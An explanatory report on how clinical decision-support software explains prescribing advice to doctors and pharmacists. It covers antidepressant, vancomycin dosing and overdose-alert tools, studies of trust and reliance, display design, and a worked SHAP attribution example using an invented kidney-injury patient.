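# Displays that show clinicians how a prescribing AI reached its recommendation

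## What an explanation display is and where prescribers meet one

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice or information at the time of a decision. In prescribing, that advice can be a drug, a dose, a warning about an order or an estimate of risk. An explanation display is the part of the screen that gives reasons for the advice. For example, if the software recommends vancomycin 750 mg every 12 hours, a line underneath showing how fast the patient clears the drug is part of the explanation display.

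Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, date the first rule-based systems to the late 1950s. In those systems, the rule that produced a recommendation was also the reason for it. Many current systems use statistical models fitted to thousands of patient records, and such a model can produce a good estimate without any reason a prescriber could read. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply reasons for these estimates.

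### The drug decisions that AI now supports

PETRUSHKA, a web tool from Oxford, helps with the choice of an antidepressant. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, set out how it works. They fitted one model to the records of 187,757 English primary care patients taking fluoxetine, to predict how severe a given patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. They fitted another to 130 randomised trials, to predict how much better or worse the same patient would do on each alternative. The software adds the two:

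predicted outcome on drug X = predicted outcome on fluoxetine + predicted difference between X and fluoxetine

It makes similar estimates for stopping the drug early and for side effects, weights the three outcomes equally, and accounts for which side effects the patient would mind most. It then produces a ranked list of drugs, which the University of Oxford (2026) presents as support for a shared decision between clinician and patient. In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of the tool group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group. The trial was not double-blind, and the 24-week depression scores, which also favoured the tool, came from fewer than half of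 the participants. The trial compared the whole tool with usual care, so its results don't show how much any reasons on the screen contributed.

Hospitals use Bayesian software to set doses. It starts from a published equation for how a typical patient handles a drug and corrects it with the individual's own blood levels. The main drug is vancomycin, an antibiotic that can injure the kidneys. Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 studies of such software in routine care, 11 of them on vancomycin. InsightRX was the most common product in the survey *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, with 40% of users. Gundlach, Kunkel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients*, followed the introduction of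 such software at a German university hospital. Kidney injury fell from 27.8% of patients to 14.0%, but the earlier patients had more often received other drugs that strain the kidneys, and the difference was no longer significant between matched patients. A clinical pharmacist ran the software and passed the dose to the physician by telephone or in writing, so the prescriber did not see the screen.

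Pharmacists are also the users when software screens prescriptions for errors. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) built in South Korea. The checker combines 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions with a machine-learning model that estimates whether an order will need a pharmacist's intervention. Flagged orders appear on a dashboard with the patient's characteristics, the type of alert and the reason for it. Over two days at the hospital where it was developed, the system flagged 88 of 466 prescriptions, and 12 of those needed an intervention.

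Other systems predict an adverse effect. In mPROVEN, a trial in primary care practices of the US health system UPMC, a model computes a weekly risk of opioid overdose, and a flag appears in the patient's record when the risk passes a threshold. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, expect results by mid-2027. A related alert has run in 13 University of Florida clinics since April 2025 and interrupts clinicians as they sign an opioid order. Hong, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, estimate that about 1 in 333 flagged patients may overdose within three months, compared with 1 in 2,600 at baseline. A clinician who sees only the flag cannot tell that "elevated risk" here means nearly eight times the usual risk but still well under 1%.

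Language models can answer drug questions in text or help check a prescription someone has already written. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tests the second use, with the model Qwen3-14B and a drug database running inside a hospital. With this assistance, pharmacists' accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and their average time per prescription fell by about half.

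Clinicians may lose more of their role in renewals than in any other prescribing decision. Doctronic, a health technology company, is piloting software in Utah that processes 30-, 60- and 90-day prescription renewals. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If a later phase removes the practitioner from individual requests, only an auditor will read the explanation, after the decision has been made.

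### Model, method and screen

Three separate components produce what people often call "the AI's explanation": a model that turns patient data into an output, a method that computes reasons for that output, and a screen that presents them. Gambetti and colleagues describe decision support as a back end, which holds the model, and a front end, which the clinician sees. The method that computes the reasons sits between the two and is easy to overlook.

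A kidney example that involves no drug decision shows that the model, the explanation method and the presentation are separate parts. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* uses XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict kidney injury after cardiac surgery. The explanation method is SHAP, which gives each piece of patient data a number for how far it moved the prediction. A force plot presents those numbers by showing how they move one patient's prediction away from a base value. A designer could keep the model and the SHAP numbers but replace the plot with a short table. A designer could also replace SHAP with a rationale written by a language model, without changing the prediction.

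Distinguishing the model, the explanation method and the chart matters when something goes wrong. The model may give a bad estimate that the method describes accurately, the method may misdescribe a good estimate, or both may be sound but the chart unreadable. Clinicians will make much the same complaint in all three cases ("I don't understand why it says this"), but redesigning the chart helps only in the last.

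### Models a clinician can read, and models that need explaining

Some models need no separate method, because a person can follow them directly. Vancomycin dosing is a good example. The quantity that matters is exposure over 24 hours, the area under the curve of blood concentration (AUC). At a steady dose,

AUC over 24 hours = daily dose ÷ clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body empties of the drug each hour. A patient on 2,000 mg a day with a clearance of 4 litres an hour has an exposure of 500 mg·h/L, inside the range of 400 to 600 that US guidelines recommend for resistant staphylococcal infections. If the kidneys falter and clearance drops to 2.5, the same dose gives 800. A display that shows the dose, the clearance and the exposure is showing the calculation itself.

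Estimating clearance from one or two blood samples is much harder to follow than the division, however, and the result depends on which population equation the software starts from. Gundlach and colleagues report that for obese patients, the software compared candidate equations and used the one that fitted best.

By contrast, *Nephrocast-V* (Ghanbari, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a deep-learning model to predict a similar quantity, vancomycin trough concentrations (the low points just before the next dose), from health record data. The model has no short equation to print on a screen, so any reasons for its predictions have to be computed afterward. Gambetti and colleagues call readable models intrinsic and added explanations post hoc. They also count the feature contributions of random forests, which average many decision trees, as partly intrinsic. That seems generous, since no prescriber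 will trace a recommendation through several hundred trees.

One dashboard can show alerts from both rules and machine-learning models. In the Korean anticoagulant checker, a rule-based alert shows which rule the order broke. A machine-learning alert shows a predicted probability, which indicates how concerned the pharmacist should be but not what to check. The system also assigns every rule-based alert a probability of 1 so that all alerts can be sorted on the same scale. Displaying that 1 as a risk would be misleading, because few of the alerts needed an intervention.

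Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output for one patient, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Both overdose alerts link to a global explanation, a sheet of frequently asked questions that covers the model's misclassification rates and limitations. The Florida sheet also covers the model's inputs. This information helps a clinic decide whether to use the alert, but it doesn't tell a doctor which of the Florida model's 57 predictors put a particular patient over the threshold. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* reports that primary care clinicians interviewed during the Florida tool's design stressed that they wanted to understand why a patient had been singled out.

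### Trust and reliance

Trust is the clinician's belief that the system's advice is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, and measuring it requires observing behaviour. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice that the clinician would otherwise have rejected. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, automation bias, for the tendency to defer to an AI's recommendation even when it is incorrect.

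High trust in dosing software can lead a pharmacist to accept a wrong dose, although designers sometimes treat it as the goal. Suppose the software uses a creatinine result from two days ago, before the patient's kidneys began to fail, and proposes a full dose of vancomycin. A pharmacist who trusts the software completely accepts the dose and overdoses the patient. A colleague who trusts it slightly less checks the date of the creatinine result and rejects the dose, but would score lower on a trust questionnaire. Jeong and colleagues found a similar fault in pilot testing, when their checker was retrieving outdated laboratory results, and corrected it. Rejecting every proposal would not solve the problem, because the pharmacist would also reject the correct doses.

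Clinicians' behaviour can differ from what they report. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for simulated patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without it. When the display also included a simple list of the variables behind the suggestion, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the list had no detectable additional influence. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Usefulness ratings don't quite measure trust, but both are self-reports. Because sepsis has no agreed correct dose, the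 experiment could measure how much doctors relied on the AI but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

Nagendran and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a psychiatric medication tool in which the researchers deliberately included poor recommendations. Explanations did not keep the participants from being misled by them.

### An invented patient

The example used from here on is an inpatient receiving two antibiotics, vancomycin and piperacillin-tazobactam. The patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, is raised, but not yet enough to count as acute kidney injury. (Gundlach and colleagues use the standard definition of acute kidney injury as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline within seven days.) A model estimates this patient's risk of kidney injury at 35%, compared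 with 10% for a reference patient.

The patient, the model and both numbers are made up for illustration and are not for use in care. The numbers are realistic in size, given the 14.0% and 27.8% in the German hospital. If the model is well calibrated, about 35 in every 100 patients with this estimate will develop kidney injury. The explanation has to account for the difference of 25 percentage points between this patient's estimate and the reference.

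### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the screen gives two reasons for the 35%: the raised creatinine, and the combination of piperacillin-tazobactam with vancomycin. Most pharmacists would find this explanation plausible. But if creatinine has no effect on this model's output, and the extra risk comes from the drug combination and a high vancomycin level, the first reason is false. This case is realistic. In *Comparison of Eight Machine Learning-based Covariate Risk Prediction Models*, Iida, Horita and colleagues (2026) used data from three hospitals to develop models of kidney injury on vancomycin. They identified five important features, which did not include creatinine: exposure on the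 second day, the trough concentration, and treatment with piperacillin-tazobactam, diuretics or vasopressors.

Now suppose the screen shows that the patient's ward made the largest contribution. If patients on that ward were sicker in the model's training records, the model may well be using the ward as a proxy for severity. The explanation would then be faithful to the model, even though it makes no sense as physiology. It would also be useful, because a pharmacist who knows that this patient is on the ward only because of a bed shortage has grounds to discount the 35%.

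Some doctors in the sepsis experiment objected that the variables in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. This could mean that the explanation misdescribed the model, that the model had learned a spurious pattern, or that it had learned a real pattern that doctors do not use.

Asking clinicians whether they like an explanation therefore tests only its plausibility. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study of sepsis prediction, a diagnostic task, in which physicians' satisfaction with explanations from LIME, another after-the-fact method, was 78%, even though the explanations proved inconsistent. Checking faithfulness requires testing the model itself. For the invented patient, a tester could start by changing the creatinine value, holding everything else fixed, and running the model again. If the 35% stays the same across the whole range of creatinine values, a sentence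 that attributes it to creatinine is probably unfaithful, even if pharmacists approve of it.

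## Finding out what prescribers and pharmacists need to know

Before choosing an explanation method, a design team needs to write down the decision that the explanation will support, who makes it, how many seconds that person has, what actions they can take, and what harm each kind of error would do. The team can then list the questions that person will have about the AI's advice.

### Describing the decision

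The decision should be narrow enough to have a short list of outcomes. "Managing the patient's antibiotics" is too broad to design for, but with "continue or change vancomycin on this morning's ward round", the team knows when the advice has to appear and which choices it has to inform.

The explanation is for whoever acts on the advice, and that person may never see the software. Physicians at the German hospital got vancomycin dosing advice from a pharmacist, so an explanation for them would have to fit into a phone call or a written note.

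The time available limits how much clinicians can read and affects when advice should appear. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) covers life-saving interventions in emergencies, not prescribing. In that setting, AI information and recommendations improved decisions even though some recommendations were wrong. It was hard to choose when to show them because information about the patient kept changing.

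Listing the actions keeps the team from explaining things that nobody can act on. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of AI explanations. One clinician objected to seeing a history of hypertension among the reasons for a risk score because nothing could be done about it: "What you want are modifiable things."

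The last entry covers two errors, acting on a false alarm and ignoring a true one. Their costs determine the risk at which an action becomes worthwhile:

threshold risk = harm of acting needlessly ÷ (harm of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed)

Suppose a team judges that replacing an antibiotic needlessly does 2 units of harm, and that replacing it for a patient who would otherwise have developed kidney injury does 3 units of good. Replacing the drug is then worthwhile only if the risk of kidney injury is above 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. An extra blood test might do 1 unit of harm and 7 units of good, which gives a threshold of 12.5%. The invented patient's 35% risk would justify the blood test but not the new antibiotic. The units are rough judgements, but in this example a display offering only "replace the drug" would omit the better option.

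To fill in these entries, a team has to talk to people who work in care. *Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure* describes 12 interviews in a Swedish health organisation, with people ranging from cardiologists to home care nurses and administrators. The designers also interviewed experts and observed the care process before testing their first rough sketches.

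### The questions clinicians ask

Clinicians in different settings ask similar questions about AI advice. For *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (2015), Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan watched eight primary care clinicians diagnose balance disorders with a prototype. The clinicians wanted to know how to interpret the system's confidence, whether the suggested disorder fitted the patient, how the system had reasoned, and how to rule out alternatives. In nine of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used explanations to check the output, and in eight they wanted information they could act on.

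For prescribing, a starting list might be:

- **What does the number mean?** For the invented patient, the display needs the outcome (kidney injury), the number of days that the 35% covers, and the 10% for comparison.
- **Why this dose, or why this risk?** A dose needs the patient's clearance and expected exposure, while a risk needs the patient data that moved the estimate.
- **Are the data current and correct?** The clinician needs the values that the software used, with their dates and times.
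- **Why not the usual drug?** If the advice departs from a guideline or from local habit, the clinician needs the reason for the difference.
- **Has the model seen patients like this?** The answer depends on who was in the training and test data. Clinicians in several of the reviewed studies doubted that models worked for unusual patients.
- **How well does it work?** This calls for test results, ideally from a trial.
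- **What can I do now?** The clinician needs the available actions, including watching and waiting.

Not every clinician needs all seven answers each time. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about alerts for deteriorating patients. Six of the 14 said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was, and two said it depended on the clinician's experience.

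There is less evidence on pharmacists. None of the 16 studies in the hospital review lists pharmacists as participants, and most of the systems predicted risks rather than advising on drugs. A team building a prescription checker should therefore treat the list as guesses to test with pharmacists.

### One patient, two displays

Suppose the software shows the invented patient's 35% risk to the doctor prescribing the antibiotics and the pharmacist checking the order. The times in this table are assumptions, and a real team would measure them on its own wards.

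| | Prescribing doctor | Checking pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Continue both antibiotics or change one | Approve the order or question it |
| Time | 20 seconds on a ward round | Two minutes, with other orders waiting |
| Actions | Continue, replace a drug, change the dose, order a blood test | Approve, check the record, call the doctor with a suggestion |
| Harm of ignoring a true warning | Avoidable kidney injury | The same injury, with one fewer chance to prevent it |
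| Harm of acting on a false alarm | A less suitable antibiotic for a serious infection | A delayed dose and an unnecessary call |
| Most pressing question | What can I do now? | Are the data current and correct? |

The doctor's display should start with the estimated risk of kidney injury, which is 35% compared with 10% for the reference patient, and the two drugs whose combination contributes to that estimate. It should also show the doctor's choices at the start, which are to repeat the creatinine test or, if the infection allows it, replace piperacillin-tazobactam. The doctor already knows the patient and has little time to check the software's inputs.

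The pharmacist may never have met the patient and has to work from the record. The pharmacist's display should show the creatinine results with their times, the last vancomycin level and when the sample was taken relative to the dose, the doses actually given, and any missing inputs. If the latest creatinine is two days old, the pharmacist can request a new test before discussing the antibiotics. A long list of treatment options would be less useful, because in this example the pharmacist has to raise any change of drug with the doctor.

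However, both screens should show the same estimate and the same main reasons. Otherwise, a pharmacist who calls about "the 35%" may be talking to a doctor who sees only "high risk".

The doctor's list of changeable factors could mislead. Van Dort and colleagues note that clinicians often read contributing factors as things to change to improve the outcome, although most of the models and explanations were not designed for that use. For example, piperacillin-tazobactam may raise the model's risk estimate, but stopping it may not lower the patient's actual risk by the same amount. The option to replace it therefore needs support from clinical evidence as well as the model.

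### An antidepressant tool in two versions

*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed design study of a drug-choice tool in this report. It concerns antidepressants and began with 30-minute remote sessions with ten primary care prescribers at a large US academic medical centre. In the first half of each session, the researchers asked what prescribers consider when choosing an antidepressant, what they do when unsure, what could be better, and what information they lack. In the second half, the researchers showed them a rough prototype with a made-up patient.

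The prototype gave a "stability score", the chance that the patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months, and a "dropout score", the chance that the patient would stop treatment early. A chart showed which items in the health record contributed to each score. The drug recommendations came from rules written by two psychopharmacologists, such as favouring bupropion for a patient with poor concentration.

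Prescribers found the charts unnecessary and poorly suited to short appointments. One said the listed features "feel a little random". Prescribers also didn't want to decide whether to trust the tool each time they used it. They expected to decide once, based on trials, endorsement by a medical society and colleagues' experience.

The clinicians also wanted to involve the patient, compare drugs and know what to do about a score. They could respond to a high dropout score with steps they already used, such as an early phone call from the clinic's pharmacist. They had no comparable response to the stability score, and one prescriber worried that a patient labelled stable might have side effects at home without getting in touch.

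The researchers then made these changes:

- They replaced the feature charts with a link to a page on how they had validated the model.
- They let prescribers edit the patient's conditions and see the recommendations change.
- They put the antidepressants side by side in a grid, similar to a table that prescribers already used.
- They gave the dropout score more prominence, with a graph of scores across patients and suggested next steps for patients in the top quarter.

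Eight prescribers, four of them from the first round, tried the new version while sharing their screens. They liked editing the conditions and found the next steps practical. But the prototype now gave some of them unexpected advice. It rated a seemingly ordinary middle-aged patient as being at high risk of dropping out of treatment, and it favoured nortriptyline, an older drug that one prescriber rarely considered even as a third choice. Most participants abandoned recommendations that conflicted with guidelines or their own knowledge, though some first wanted to know whether the patient was likely to stop because of side effects or because the drug wouldn't work.

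After the first round, the team had good reason to remove explanations of individual predictions, but the second round showed when prescribers would want them. The old charts would probably not have helped, because they listed correlated items from the record and prescribers were asking about causes. Jacobs and colleagues propose an on-demand explanation of how and why the advice differs from the guideline. They did not build or test it in this study, which also included no patients or pharmacists. A team following their example should include some surprising advice in its first prototype.

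### Two design studies outside prescribing

In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues completed one cycle of prototyping, testing and redesign for a system that predicts heart attacks. They developed the explanation method without users and had health workers test the screen. The prototype showed the patient's past diagnoses as dots on a timeline, coloured the ones that mattered to the prediction, and added a one-sentence explanation containing diagnosis codes.

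The researchers recruited 45 health workers online and analysed the answers of 41, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack, saw the AI's advice and estimated again. They did this once with an explanation and once without, for two similar patients. The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the AI's advice

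The AI's advice was always 100%, so a participant who moved from 40% to 60% would score 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. The median was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it. Yet participants did not report significantly more trust in the version with explanations. Participants relied more on the advice when it was explained, but because the advice was correct in every case, we can't tell whether explanations would help people reject bad advice.

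In their written comments, many participants complained of too much information and confusing codes. They asked for plain language, a percentage, a time frame, suggested steps and evidence of accuracy. The redesign starts with a list of patients and their risks. A doctor who wants more can open a patient's basic details, then a plain one-sentence explanation, then the relevant diagnoses on a timeline, and finally the full history. The codes appear only when the doctor points at a diagnosis in that last view.

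The new screens address the complaints about clutter and codes, but their description doesn't mention the suggested steps or the evidence of accuracy. Ten members of the research team then judged the new version easier to use than the old one, but they had no medical background, so clinicians still need to test it.

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) involved users earlier. Their planned system recommends ventilator settings in intensive care, a treatment decision but not a drug decision. Before building the mock-up, they showed future users sketches of 17 kinds of explanation in a questionnaire and kept the five that users preferred. They put a warning about unusual input values and a certainty rating beside the recommendation. On a second screen, they put the available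 inputs, the importance of each input and a simplified rule.

The team showed the mock-up to four doctors and four nurses in separate groups, partly so that the doctors would not influence the nurses. Each group examined the screens in silence, discussed them, answered comprehension questions, chose between variants and rated them. Both groups could read the chart showing how important each input was, but the nurses doubted that anyone in their role would use it, and one doctor asked what consequences to draw from it.

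Doctors chose the most detailed version of the input list, with values and times, while nurses chose the shortest. But nurses did want to see the exact value that had triggered a warning and to be able to correct wrong inputs. All four doctors understood the simplified rule but rejected it because they feared it would give less experienced users a false sense of understanding the model.

The researchers made small refinements between the two sessions and never showed the rule to the nurses. For the next version, not yet built, they plan shorter defaults with more detail on request, a clearer axis on the importance chart, and alternative designs for the information beside the recommendation. The contrast between doctors and nurses supports designing for each role, but eight participants are too few to be sure. All four doctors had already worked on the project and the nurses were new to it,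 so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

### Why interviews need observation

People can describe their preferences without knowing how they will act when they use a display. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of explanations did not match their prescribing. Giving clinicians what they ask for can also do harm. The clinicians in the balance-disorder study wanted better explanations, but Bussone and colleagues found that fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis increased both trust and overreliance.

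In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work, so a researcher can compare their words with their actions. In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) used this method with eight doctors and eight pharmacists from UK oncology departments. Each participant checked ten prescriptions using a mock-up that recommended confirming or rejecting each one. Some recommendations were wrong. The sessions covered five types of explanation.

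Many participants skipped explanations because they seemed long, repetitive, irrelevant or likely to slow the task. Others read them and drew the wrong conclusion, or looked only for confirmation of what they already believed. One participant could not later recall an explanation she had skipped, so researchers would have learned little about it from an interview alone. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes the same participants as generally favourable toward explanations.

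Naiseh and colleagues then held two design sessions with eight other doctors, who sketched their own screens. The doctors asked for layers of detail, grouping of related data, and control over the order and type of explanation. Two wanted to see only features with at least a 15% influence. These requests would make the screen shorter, but they could worsen one of the errors from the first phase, because a doctor who chooses which reasons to see can more easily find the ones that agree with a first impression. The researchers also recommend deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that interrupt habitual approval.

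In *Exploring the factors influencing pharmacists' therapeutic reasoning in decision-making*, pharmacists practised for a think-aloud session by talking through two small puzzles, such as multiplying 12 by 17. They then heard an example from the researcher and worked through three patient cases. After 15 seconds of silence, the researcher could prompt them to keep talking. An interview supplemented the recordings.

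For the invented patient, a researcher could give pharmacists the 35% estimate with a two-day-old creatinine result and note whether they check the result's date before approving the order. Afterwards, the researcher can ask those who didn't whether they saw the date and what they thought it meant. Talking slows people down, and a pharmacist under observation may read more carefully than usual, so the team should time ordinary checks separately, without asking anyone to talk.

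Users should also be observed again some months after launch. Rahman and colleagues found that explanations mattered most for establishing trust in a new tool and less as clinicians became familiar with it. In the oncology sessions, some participants began to overlook details within the hour because the explanations looked like ones they had already seen.

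## Showing which patient data moved the recommendation

A feature attribution is a set of numbers showing how far each piece of patient data moved the model's output from a reference value. SHAP, the most widely used method for tabular patient data, divides this difference among the pieces of data using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint winnings among its players. For the invented patient, SHAP divides the 25-percentage-point rise in the risk of kidney injury between the raised creatinine and the piperacillin-tazobactam.

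### Calculating the attributions

The calculation needs the model's output for every combination of the two factors:

| Factors present | Model's risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Raised creatinine only | 20% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam only | 15% |
| Both | 35% |

Creatinine alone adds 10 points and the drug alone adds 5. If these effects simply added up, a patient with both factors would have a risk of 25%. The model gives 35%, so another 10 points appear only when the two occur together. This extra effect is called an interaction, and it isn't obvious which factor it should be attributed to.

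Shapley's rule is to add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes:

| Order | Creatinine adds | Drug adds |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 35 − 20 = 15 |
| Drug first | 35 − 15 = 20 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

Each factor's attribution is its own effect plus half of the interaction. This gives 15 points for creatinine and 10 for the drug, which add up to 25.

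Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the general formula for any number of factors:

φᵢ = sum over every S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for factor i, d is the number of factors, and S is any set of the other factors, including the empty set. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those factors are present. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two factors, this share is always one half, so the table takes a plain average.

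### What happens when the drug is removed

The drug's attribution is 10 points, but removing the drug lowers the model's risk estimate from 35% to 20%, a fall of 15 points. Returning creatinine to normal lowers the estimate by 20 points, although creatinine's attribution is 15. The two falls add up to 35 points, more than the whole rise in risk, because removing either factor also removes the entire interaction between them.

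A doctor who sees "piperacillin-tazobactam: +10" will probably assume that the estimate would be 25% without the drug. To show the estimate without the drug, a designer has to run the model again. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which is separate from the attribution.

### Choosing the reference patient

The attributions also depend on who the patient is compared with, even when the patient's data and the model stay the same. Suppose the reference patients have normal creatinine but all receive piperacillin-tazobactam. Their risk is 15%, leaving only 20 points to explain. The drug no longer distinguishes this patient from the reference, so its attribution falls to zero, while creatinine's rises to 20. If half of the reference patients receive the drug, the average reference risk is 12.5%, and the attributions are 17.5 for creatinine and 5 for the drug.

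This could easily happen by accident. If nearly everyone on vancomycin at a hospital also gets piperacillin-tazobactam, using a reference group drawn from local records would mean that piperacillin-tazobactam almost never showed up on the display.

*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) uses the values expected in an average healthy patient as its reference. That suits a screening programme, but for a ward pharmacist it would present everything that goes with being in hospital as a reason for the risk. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Zero is an especially poor choice for creatinine, since no living patient has that value.

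The doctor is deciding whether to keep the invented patient on piperacillin-tazobactam, so a reasonable reference is an inpatient with normal creatinine who takes vancomycin but not piperacillin-tazobactam. The screen should name the reference beside the chart ("compared with patients on vancomycin alone whose creatinine is normal").

### Reading the chart

A waterfall chart starts at the reference value and moves one step for each factor. For the invented patient, it starts at 10%, rises 15 points to 25% for creatinine, then rises another 10 points to 35% for the drug. A factor that lowered the risk would appear as a downward step. A bar chart draws each factor's contribution from a common zero line, which makes the contributions easier to compare but omits the starting and final risks unless the designer prints them.

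The intermediate levels of a waterfall chart are easy to misread. The 25% in the middle looks like the model's risk estimate for a patient with raised creatinine alone, but that estimate is 20%. Software usually sorts the steps by size, so their order doesn't reflect what happened to the patient or how the model worked.

Units can cause a bigger problem. Many programs plot SHAP values for risk models in log-odds, the logarithm of risk ÷ (1 − risk), because models such as XGBoost add up their trees on that scale. In log-odds, the invented patient's attributions are about 0.96 and 0.61. A clinician can't convert 0.96 to percentage points without knowing the starting risk, since adding 0.96 raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 72%. Designers who intend to show percentages should compute the attributions on the probability scale.

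### Attribution and causation

The 15-point fall is a change in the model's estimate, not the effect of stopping the drug in a real patient. Researchers have studied that causal effect for this combination of antibiotics in hospital records and in a randomised trial.

Hospital records make vancomycin with piperacillin-tazobactam look harmful to the kidneys. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Association between concomitant use of vancomycin-piperacillin/tazobactam and acute kidney injury*, pooled 35 studies, nearly all retrospective, with 39,554 patients. Kidney injury occurred in 25.5% of patients on this combination and in 16.5% of those on vancomycin with cefepime, another broad-spectrum antibiotic. A model trained on such records would learn this difference, and SHAP would faithfully attribute the higher predicted risk to piperacillin-tazobactam.

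The ACORN trial did not find that difference. Qian, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Cefepime versus Piperacillin-Tazobactam in Adults Hospitalized with Acute Infection*, randomised adults to one of the two drugs and analysed 2,511 of them, 77% of whom were on vancomycin at enrolment. The highest stage of kidney injury or death by day 14 did not differ between the groups (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.13). Patients on cefepime had fewer days alive and free of delirium and coma, so replacing piperacillin-tazobactam with cefepime may carry its own risk.

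*Nut Cracked?* (Pogue and Aitken, 2023) discusses why the records and the trial might disagree. Doctors may give the combination to patients who were already more likely to develop kidney injury. Piperacillin may also block one of the routes the kidneys use to clear creatinine, which would raise its level in the blood without damaging the kidneys. The usual definition of acute kidney injury relies on creatinine, so a model's training data would include some of these harmless rises as injuries.

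However, ACORN doesn't settle whether this holds for longer courses, because patients typically received the study drug for only three days and vancomycin for two. Among survivors who took the study drug for at least 72 hours, Pogue and Aitken calculate kidney injury rates of 28.5% with piperacillin-tazobactam and 22.9% with cefepime. They caution that such subgroup comparisons lose the protection of randomisation. A later observational study of septic shock, *A National Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing the Effects of Cefepime Versus Piperacillin-Tazobactam*, found no difference, with or without vancomycin. So for a short course, the real benefit of switching may be close to zero, even though the model's estimate falls by 15 points.

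Some attributions would be dangerous to act on. Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained a model on 20,058 intensive care patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In their SHAP analysis, receiving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, increased predicted mortality. In the first 24 hours, 42.8% of the patients who died had received it, compared with 16.2% of survivors. Nguyen and Mittal interpret the drug as a sign of unstable circulation. They are surely right, since doctors give it to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low. A display that listed norepinephrine as a changeable risk factor could lead clinicians to stop a treatment that is keeping the patient alive.

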